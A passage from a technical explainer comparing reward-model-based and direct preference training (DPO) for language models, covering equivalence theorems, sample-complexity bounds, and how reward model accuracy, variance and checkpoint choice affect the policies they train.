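Swamy and colleagues prove that training with and without a separate reward model leads to the same policy under ideal conditions. In the simplest version, $\beta=1$ and there is no reference model, so the second stage maximises the average score plus a bonus for randomness. A policy's score for a response is then its log-probability, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The two model classes match if the reward models can express exactly the scoring functions given by the policies' log-probabilities.

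Direct training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. Reward-model training minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it finds the same function, $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. The second stage then optimises a policy against the log-probabilities of $\hat\pi$. The optimum is $\hat\pi$ itself, just as a policy optimised against its own implicit reward doesn't change, so both methods give the same policy. The proof assumes exact optimisation and a unique best fit, but it holds for any number of comparisons, whichever responses they cover.

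With a reference model, the theorem needs a further condition. The best-fitting policy has probabilities proportional to the product of $\hat\pi$'s and the reference model's. A limited class could contain $\hat\pi$ but not this policy, or the reverse, so Swamy and colleagues assume that it contains both. An assumption that a model class contains the ideal solution is called a realizability assumption.

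They also prove that sampling can be redundant when training on demonstrations. SPIN trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own responses. In a variant with a linear loss, the model's own responses contribute only the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over samples from $\pi_\theta$. That average is zero because probabilities sum to one, so the expected training step is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

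### A comparison with matched models

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The policy and the explicit reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same data.

Offline training used DPO on the human comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. Both versions used the same optimiser, settings and number of training steps. The online version was simpler than PPO because the policy wrote all its summaries before training began, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes.

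GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. Online training had a higher win rate, by about 10 to 12 points across the amounts of comparison data they tried. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished DPO more than a second pass over the human comparisons did.

GPT-4o's preferences can't fully explain this, because the extra online round also improved a measure computed without GPT-4o. That measure combined the policy's fit to the human comparisons with its closeness to the reference model.

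The gap is consistent with the theorem, because sharing a body and a checkpoint makes the reward and policy classes similar but not necessarily identical.

### Explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations and argue that the first five are insufficient.

Tang and colleagues had concluded from earlier experiments that responses from the current policy are more useful for training. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these responses come from a reward model trained on the old data. In principle, one could use that reward model to compute the optimal policy without sampling from the current one. Fresh responses are therefore unnecessary in theory, but a policy trained for a limited number of steps might still learn more from them.

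DPO has little control over the probabilities of responses outside its data, so the policy may drift from the reference model in unwanted ways. Song and colleagues proved that, for this reason, offline methods need comparisons with broader coverage. However, adding a KL penalty computed on fresh samples to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. Swamy and colleagues think drift explains only part of the gap.

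Extra labelled responses might make a good policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. Similarly, filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely changed.

Reward models may benefit more than policies from broader training data. In a maze, a reward model can learn what counts as success by seeing successful routes preferred to all others, whereas a policy needs to learn the right direction at every junction. To test this, Swamy and colleagues created a narrower dataset from the fine-tuned policy's summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Online training still improved the policy after DPO.

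But online training from the original checkpoint now only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to both methods training on samples from the same policy. The offline data were now fresh too, so the result also fits the view that fresh responses matter and is only weak evidence against it.

Reward models may generalise better than policies when scoring unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model, a policy's log-probabilities without a reference model, and the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy. The explicit model predicted held-out human choices best, and the DPO policy's implicit reward predicted them worst. The three ranked in the same order in best-of-$n$ sampling as $n$ increased.

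The explicit model was already better on familiar data, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses can't fully explain its lead. Some of the lead might come from the training settings, since the explicit model's learning rate was ten times that of the other two scorers and its batch size was half theirs.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward model is easier to learn than a good policy when there is a generation-verification gap. Large neural networks trained by gradient descent often learn simple functions even when they can express complicated ones, so reward-model training might find a simple reward from relatively few comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage would then search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

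They prove a version of this claim. The theorem assumes that the policy class can express the optimal policy for the learned simple reward, and that the resulting policy's implicit reward is also simple. Under these assumptions, two-stage training finds the best-fitting policy among those that are optimal for simple rewards. The theorem doesn't show that a simple reward explains human preferences, or that training will find that reward.

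This also explains why rewards and policies aren't equally easy to learn, even though the conversion between them is exact. DPO's token scores are Q-values, which include a token's effect on everything that may follow. Converting a reward into Q-values requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, while converting Q-values into a policy only requires a softmax. DPO therefore has to learn the solution to the reinforcement learning problem directly from comparisons.

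### Removing the generation-verification gap

If simpler rewards explain online training's advantage, the advantage should disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

In the first test, the policy wrote two-word summaries. Shorter responses require less planning, so the policy should be almost as easy to learn as the reward. GPT-4o wrote and compared the training summaries. A round of online training raised the DPO policy's win rate by only about one point.

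In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the response in the same order. A perfect reward model for this task would need the reference summary for each post, and a policy with the same information could copy it. Online training didn't improve the DPO policy. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't already reached the highest possible score.

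Both results match the prediction, but each test also changed something else. Two-word summaries leave little room for variation in wording. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were the best and worst of 25 responses from the fine-tuned policy, so they already resembled online training data.

If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited human data. Swamy and colleagues found that it stayed about the same across the amounts of data they tested. They suggest that learning the policy fully would require far more comparisons than the dataset contains, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

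### When the model classes are too small

The equivalence theorem with a reference model assumes realizability. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption. It measures a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. The analysis first assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, to separate the effect of model classes from that of limited data.

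| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as two-stage training, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes match; otherwise either can be better |

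When only the policy class is too small, two-stage training learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three responses, DPO gave the most weight to the most frequent comparisons and reduced the average reward from 2 to 1.97. With unlimited data, a reward model could learn the correct scores for all three responses, including the one that rarely appeared in comparisons. Training on those scores would move the policy in the opposite direction and raise the average reward to about 2.02.

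When the reward class is too small but the policy class is not, the first stage loses information that DPO can still use. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reward model has to give B and C the same score. If the comparisons use responses sampled from the reference model, the best-fitting reward model scores both 1.27 points above A. The resulting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.396, 0.403 and 0.201. Its true objective value is 0.61, while DPO could reach the optimum of 0.68.

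This case could arise in practice because developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as Ouyang and colleagues did. But a smaller model may still be large enough if the reward is simple.

Training with or without a separate reward model gives the same policy even when the reward and policy classes are both too small for realizability to hold, as long as the classes match after accounting for the reference model and $\beta$. The reason is the same as in Swamy and colleagues' proof.

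#### Fresh labels and fresh responses

Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can beat both two-stage training and offline DPO when the model classes match but are too small. A limited model can't fit every comparison well, so it helps to choose comparisons that matter for the responses the policy currently produces. When only the policy class is too small, online DPO can't always match two-stage training, even with a specially designed sampling method.

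However, their online DPO gets new labels from the true preferences, whereas Swamy and colleagues' version gets its labels from a reward model trained on the original comparisons. New true labels add information, so the benefit of those labels doesn't explain why online training helped in Swamy and colleagues' experiment.

Shi and colleagues tested their theory with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its output layer and last block. The results matched the theory when only one model was weak. When both were weak, online DPO and two-stage training differed, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to an especially weak reward model.

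### Learning from limited data

With limited data, one route can be better even if both model classes contain the ideal solution. Shi and colleagues show this with a task in which a response has only two tokens, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each possible first token has a list of $d$ features, $\psi(y_1)$, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. The second token adds a further reward, $g(y_1,y_2)$. With everything measured in units of $\beta$, the scores that the two models have to learn for the first token are

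$$\text{reward model: } \mathbf{w}^\top\psi(y_1), \qquad \text{policy: } \mathbf{w}^\top\psi(y_1)+\log\mathbb{E}_{y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_1)}\big[e^{g(y_1,y_2)}\big].$$

The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ has only $k$ nonzero entries, so the reward model has a simple pattern to learn. The policy's score includes an extra term for the reward that the second token is likely to add after each first token. This term can depend on all $d$ features, which makes the policy's score much harder to learn.

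From $n$ comparisons, a reward model trained with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the policy's error is at least about $d/n$. With $d = 10{,}000$ features, of which $k = 10$ matter, and $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons, these bounds are about 0.1 and 1. Above about 1.1 million comparisons, $d/n$ is smaller, so these bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model. Fitting the reward model with a method that needs more computation gives an error of about $k\log d/n$, which keeps the advantage at any sample size.

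This result supports the idea that rewards can be easier to learn than policies, even when both models have the same number of parameters. But the task is highly simplified, and Shi and colleagues assume that the weights for the second token are already known. Ordinary reward-model training also doesn't include the penalty for nonzero weights. For the result to apply to language models, training would need to favour simple rewards in some other way.

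Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of safety or general quality. Explicit reward models learned more from small samples than DPO's implicit rewards did. This supports the theory's prediction but doesn't show that sparse rewards caused the difference.

#### Bounds for linear rewards

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches when the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ fixed features. The policy is log-linear: its probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They measure how far each policy's true reward falls below the best policy's, without subtracting the KL penalty.

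If both classes contain the ideal solution, the error from limited data is of the order

$$\text{two-stage training: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features. Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.

If both models have $d$ features, the two expressions are equal at $n=d/\beta^2$, which is 400,000 comparisons for 4,000 features and $\beta=0.1$. Two-stage training has the smaller error below that number, and DPO does above it. If $\beta$ can be adjusted to the amount of data, the best choice for DPO is of the order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which changes DPO's error to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features.

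Nika and colleagues argue that when decisions affect later ones, the policy is usually more complicated than the reward, because it has to account for the future consequences of each action. This can be true even when the reward has few features.

DPO has an advantage if the reward model can't express the true reward. Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and the closest reward the model can express is wrong by up to 0.05. The bound for two-stage training then includes an extra 0.1 that more data can't remove. DPO can reduce its corresponding error by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, if its policy class contains the optimal policy and the theorem's other conditions hold.

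These bounds are hard to apply to language models, which learn their own features. A reward model and a policy may have nearly the same number of parameters, but that doesn't show how many features each needs for a particular task.

### Simple rewards or token-level scores

According to Swamy and colleagues, learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to generate good responses. An experiment by Razin and colleagues contradicts the strongest version of this explanation, because their implicit reward model was as accurate as an explicit one at judging Hamiltonian cycles, even though it could not generate them. Razin and colleagues instead attribute implicit models' errors to dependence on exact tokens.

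The formulas suggest a way to reconcile this with the theory of simpler rewards. Suppose correct responses earn 1, incorrect ones earn 0, and the reference model has a probability $c$ of completing a partial response correctly. The value of that partial response is

$$V=\beta\log\big(1+c\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the value is about 0.93 if the reference model succeeds half the time, but only 0.0000002 if it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. For a hard cycle problem, the value could stay close to zero until the response is nearly complete. An ideal implicit reward model would then have little to learn about planning and could mainly check the finished route. In a summary, early words can noticeably change the chance of a good result, so the model would also have to learn those effects.

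Swamy and colleagues' explanation may therefore apply better when the reference model sometimes succeeds than when it almost never does, but neither group tested this.

Both explanations could also apply to the same task. A simple reward could make an explicit model easier to train, while dependence on exact tokens could make an implicit one less accurate on the policy's new wording. Swamy and colleagues doubted that better generalisation was the root cause, partly because they saw no clear reason why models trained on the same data from the same checkpoint would generalise differently. Razin and colleagues' analysis of training steps provides one.

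The tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L can't distinguish between these explanations. Short summaries offer few chances to reword a response, and ROUGE-L rewards exact wording, so an explicit reward model's ability to recognise paraphrases would help less in both. A better test would add paraphrases to the training comparisons without changing the task. Implicit reward models should then catch up if the gap comes from their dependence on wording, but most of the gap should remain if it comes from the complexity of the policy.

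### Recent comparisons

Some comparisons give the two routes different information. When Zhang and colleagues compared DDO-RM with DPO, only DDO-RM used a reward model. They say it would be fairer to compare DDO-RM with PPO using the same reward model.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran a more closely matched experiment with dialogue data in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They replaced the human labels with preferences from a reward model based on Mistral 7B, so they knew the true probability of each choice. They then trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, using the same checkpoint for the policy and the explicit reward model.

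Three rounds of online DPO, with labels from the explicit model, beat offline DPO at both sizes. The explicit model also estimated the true probabilities better than the implicit one and was more accurate on generated responses. The optimiser, learning rate and batch size were the same throughout, which removes one weakness of Swamy and colleagues' comparison. However, the true preferences came from an explicit reward model, so the task may have favoured explicit models.

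The same paper introduces DP3O, which uses an explicit reward model without generating fresh responses. It first trains the model on the recorded comparisons, then uses its estimated probabilities as labels for the same pairs. If the model estimates that people prefer the first response with probability $p$, and the policy's implicit reward gap is $d$, the loss for that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

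An ordinary label treats a choice as certain even if people make it only 73% of the time. Training on a probability of 0.73 gives the policy a more accurate target and reduces the noise from individual choices. DP3O can also mix the reward model's estimates with the original labels, in case the reward model is wrong.

In tests on chat and other tasks, DP3O performed about as well as online DPO with about 42% less training time. This suggests that much of the benefit of online training can come from the reward model rather than the fresh responses. But DP3O trains its reward model from a helper language model, which may supply knowledge that the policy lacks.

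Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B points the same way, because the choice of scorer mattered more there than having fresh responses.

Fresh responses can still help by showing where the policy misranks its own likely outputs. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), fixed comparisons can hide these errors, and online preference training remains limited by what the policy generates.

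The advantage of online training varies with the task and model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares algorithms on Qwen2.5 models using the same code and training data. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.0% with SGRPO, an online method, and 49.1% with DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, with 34.0% against 32.5%. The online advantage at 1.5 billion parameters also disappeared on the harder MATH benchmark, where five training methods scored within 0.54 points of each other.

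Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than the original after correcting for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. At that size, online training made more difference than changing the DPO loss. The result may not apply to rewards learned from human preferences, because programs can check the answers to GSM8K problems.

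## Matching a reward model to the policy it trains

A developer choosing a separate reward model has to consider both its accuracy and the policy it will train. Two reward models with the same accuracy can produce policies of very different quality, and a reward model that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

### Gains that level off

*It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen et al., 2024) paired ten reward models with ten policies. All of them started from LLaMA2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, and differed in how much training data they had received. The task was to answer questions from the StackExchange websites. Better reward models and better starting policies both led to better policies after training, but only up to a point, after which improving either model brought no further gain.

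To find the cause, the researchers had two of the policies answer 1,000 questions and asked people to choose between the answers. The best reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs, according to the body of the paper, though the abstract gives 35%. The same model did well on recorded answers to the same questions, so it struggled with the text the policies wrote. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between people, since even Ouyang and colleagues' trained contractors disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons.

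Removing the questions that caused disagreement and repeating the reinforcement learning produced a significantly better policy. That requires human judgements, so Lu and colleagues proposed an automatic measure called SEAM. For a prompt $x$ with a known good answer $y^+$ and a set of known worse answers $y^-$, its basic form is

$$\sum_{y^-}\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^-\mid x)\,\max\{r_\phi(x,y^-)-r_\phi(x,y^+),\,0\},$$

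where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. A worse answer counts only if the reward model scores it above the good one, and it counts for more if the policy is likely to write it. The same reward model can therefore be safe on a prompt with one policy and risky with another.

The worse answers used in SEAM come from similar questions, GPT-4 or an adversarial attack on the reward model. None comes from the policy, so SEAM can miss the policy's own typical mistakes. Filtering the training prompts with SEAM still improved results by 4.5%, and using it to decide where to add training data improved them by 4% over ordinary data augmentation.

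### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often compare published reward models by their benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused requests from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

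The researchers then checked whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, and 113 reward models chose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of their choices at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

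Even this result depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 responses from those policies were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They picked a weaker policy because it showed larger differences between the reward models.

Benchmark scores were much worse at predicting the results of PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT and averaged the results on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

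| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3 8B, deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

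The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 responses, yet PPO with them hardly improved the policy. Of the reward models trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes, one built on Tülu scored 67.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's score to 60.4. Two built on Llama scored 72.9 and 71.9 but raised it only to 54.5 and 55.8. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

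Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B come from the same pretrained model, so the mismatch is due to differences in their post-training, not in their size or architecture.

The benchmark did identify the reward models trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the PPO result, and the best policy came from the model with the second-lowest score. The Llama-based models also led on most of the older benchmarks, so choosing a different benchmark wouldn't have solved the problem.

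Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch does so much damage. They found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so PPO might push a policy towards that model's style and away from its own strengths, but they didn't test this. The result also comes from one starting policy and only three reward models from a different base.

#### Other tests of accuracy

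Even when a reward model and a policy start from the same model, the reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well the policy will do when optimised against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also the policy, and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and measured how much was lost by optimising for one of the others instead. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and at 0.64 with those of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce noticeably different policies.

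Best-of-n sampling may be more predictable because it stays close to the original policy, with a bounded KL divergence. PPO can move much further from it, so it reaches responses unlike those in the accuracy test. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, which lets the policy move even further than usual.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used each of nine leading public reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined a different set of DPO training pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models.

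The best trained policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original policy. Four of the nine reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, produced policies that scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the human results.

Frick and colleagues proposed their own benchmark as a replacement and reported a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measures and subjects, and picking the best one based on so few models overstates its correlation.

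Later work has not found a dependable benchmark either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduced a benchmark for how well reward models adapt to individual users. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.14 for two existing benchmarks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily train better policies.

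### Prompted models and trained scorers

RewardBench 2 also compares trained reward models with general chat models prompted to judge responses. Malik and colleagues tried two methods with the chat models, asking them to choose the best of four responses or to rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better. When rating responses separately, the models often gave several the same score.

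| Scorer | Kind | Average | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Explicit reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit, 72B | Trained generative judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted chat model | 79.5 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted chat model | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters beat much more capable general models on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the reward model in mathematics, where working through the problem helps a judge, but 18 points lower on staying on topic. The general models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may well rank differently.

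Accuracy is also a weak predictor of policy performance for generative judges. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with several judges and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. On one benchmark, where the judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a measure that also assessed the reasons behind each verdict reached a correlation of 0.95. A judge may therefore choose the right response for a bad reason, then misjudge new kinds of responses from the policy. The paper introduced this measure itself, so the result needs an independent check.

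### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. They define reward variance for a prompt as the variance of the scores of responses drawn from the policy:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r_\phi(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

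Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Responses that the policy almost never generates therefore have little effect on it, even if the reward model separates them well.

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the weights in the direction that raises the average score fastest. Suppose that a policy has a separate logit for each complete response. Without a KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of response $y$ is

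$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score. If all likely responses score about the same, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. For unlikely responses, the probability in front is close to zero. Training then has little to work with, even if the ranking is perfect.

For example, suppose a prompt has a poor, a good and an excellent response, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward model X scores them 0, 0.02 and 1, in the right order. Reward model Y scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, so it ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. The table compares two starting policies, and its last two columns show how fast the average true reward initially rises.

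| Policy's probabilities (poor, good, excellent) | Variance with X | Variance with Y | True gain with X | True gain with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.247 | 0.0013 | 0.061 |
| 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.122 | 0.061 |

The first policy mostly writes the poor and good responses, which X scores almost the same. Its true reward initially rises about 45 times as fast with Y, the less accurate reward model, as with X. This advantage is temporary, because with continued training on Y the policy would settle on the good response and never reach the excellent one. The second policy often writes the excellent response, and its true reward rises twice as fast with X as with Y.

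Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, and that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. Both of these proofs use the simplified policy with one logit per response.

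Comparing the variance of reward scores makes sense only if the scores are on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance without adding information. GRPO usually divides scores by the group's standard deviation, which can enlarge small gaps but also enlarges meaningless differences between responses of equal quality.

#### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on general instructions with each of six reward models, treating an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One of the six was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores compressed, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

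An average of variance and accuracy correlated with the gain at 0.94, so accuracy still mattered. The negative correlation for accuracy alone is partly due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. In the first passes over the data, some of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM's original scores, but their advantage did not last.

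A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, and the best reward model varied with the policy. One reward model gave the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

Reward variance may help explain why the benchmark predicted best-of-n results so much better than PPO results. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Malik and colleagues didn't report the variance of their 17 reward models for the Tülu policy, so it isn't clear how much of the difference variance explains.

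### Errors that depend on the policy

A policy also determines which of a reward model's mistakes matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with the same kind of gradient. If a reward model scores a response wrongly but still below the policy's average, training will usually make the response less likely. Mistakes about responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

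Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose that an excellent response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and that the policy writes them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.79. Its average reward is −0.62. The gradient for the excellent response's logit is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre response's is 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The mediocre response's probability grows so much faster that it crowds out the excellent one, and training can stall for a long time with the policy writing mostly mediocre responses. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 prevents this.

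The same effect can occur when a program supplies the reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. In these cases, rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both.

They used this analysis to design a harm-aware version of accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. For example, if the policy's average is 0.5 and a reward model scores the preferred response 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, the ranking is wrong but doesn't count as a harmful error, because 0.3 is below 0.5. Calculating the average requires sampling from the policy, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

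Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 in the main experiment, and some correlations were negative. Taking the policy into account improves the prediction, but not yet enough for a developer to pick the best reward model without training anything.

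### Choosing a starting checkpoint

For PPO, the evidence favours building the reward model from the same family of checkpoints as the policy, though the two don't have to start from exactly the same weights. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, two reward models built on the post-reinforcement-learning checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B raised the earlier SFT policy to scores of 59.8 and 59.9, about as high as reward models built on the SFT checkpoint did.

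A reward model may score higher on benchmarks if it is built on a different checkpoint from the policy's. With the same combined training data, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.2 for the best one built on Tülu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own checkpoint. A public reward model from another family can still be a good choice for best-of-n sampling.

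Frick and colleagues found that a reward model from the policy's own family is not always the better choice. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve it, while one from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised its Arena score by 26 points. They used DPO on pairs chosen from the policy's responses, which is closer to best-of-n sampling than to PPO. A mismatch may do less damage when the reward model only selects from responses the policy has already written.

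A reward model and policy that share a starting point also don't need to be the same size. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained a 7-billion-parameter policy better than a reward model of the policy's size, which tended to reward longer answers. With the larger reward model, the policy's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was about 3% higher, though code results differed by less than 1%. Swamy and colleagues saw no clear benefit from larger reward models in summarisation, so the benefit probably depends on how hard the responses are to judge.

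### Retraining on fresh outputs

As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. Comparing five of the reward models in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment shows how much the source of the training responses matters. Each learned from a different mixture of responses from the initial policy and other models, all labeled by ArmoRM.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
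|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Replacing half of the reward model's training data with the policy's responses raised accuracy on those responses by more than five points and barely lowered it elsewhere. Replacing all of the data added only two more points and lowered accuracy on other models' responses by nearly 13 points. A mixture therefore looks safer than training only on the policy's latest responses, especially since the policy may later produce responses unlike its current ones.

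This supports adding fresh comparisons but doesn't show how often to add them, because the researchers trained each reward model only once, before reinforcement learning. Fresh responses also need new labels, and labels from the old reward model would repeat its mistakes. PRIME can update its reward model continually because a program checks the answers, but a team that relies on human judgement has to pay for each round of labelling.

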